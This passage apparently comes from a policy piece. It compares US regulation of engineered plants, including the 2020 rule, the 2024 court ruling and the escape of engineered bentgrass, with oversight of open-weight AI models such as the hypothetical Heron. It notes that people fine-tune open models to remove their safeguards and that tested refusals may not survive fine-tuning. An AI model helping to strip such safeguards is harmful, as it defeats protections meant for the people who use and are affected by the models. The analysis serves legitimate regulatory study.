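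The legal basis has changed twice since then. A 2020 rule replaced petitions and extensions with a system of exemptions and new reviews. It allowed more reuse, because a new plant could be exempt if the department had already reviewed the same combination of plant, trait and biological mechanism. In December 2024 a federal court in California threw out the 2020 rule, restoring the older regulations, including extensions.

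Extensions have not produced a failure as well known as the hip implant's, which is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The department generally stops monitoring a plant once it is no longer regulated, and in 2008 the Government Accountability Office reported that federal agencies had no coordinated programme to watch for undesirable effects from engineered crops on the market. The review also covers only whether a plant is likely to act as a pest, not whether it is safe in every respect.

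Like open weights, and unlike devices, plants can spread without their developer's help. Engineered bentgrass, a grass used on golf courses, escaped from test fields in Oregon in the early 2000s and was still growing wild years later. The department does not normally require a new review when breeders cross two non-regulated plants, a step similar to merging two assessed models.

But breeders face limits that people who modify software don't. An apple tree takes years to bear fruit, and crossing two apples almost always produces another apple. A merged model is much less predictable, and the person who merged it can publish the result the same day. Few people have any reason to turn a non-browning apple into a pest, but many have already fine-tuned open models to remove their safeguards.

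The plant procedure would work better for narrow changes, such as adding the same few medical terms to two closely related versions of Heron. Even then, a regulator could not assume that the change affected only vocabulary. Okanagan could compare the Fuji with the earlier apples and expect the Fuji's descendants to keep the trait, but Heron's developer cannot expect the refusals it tested to remain after someone else fine-tunes the model.
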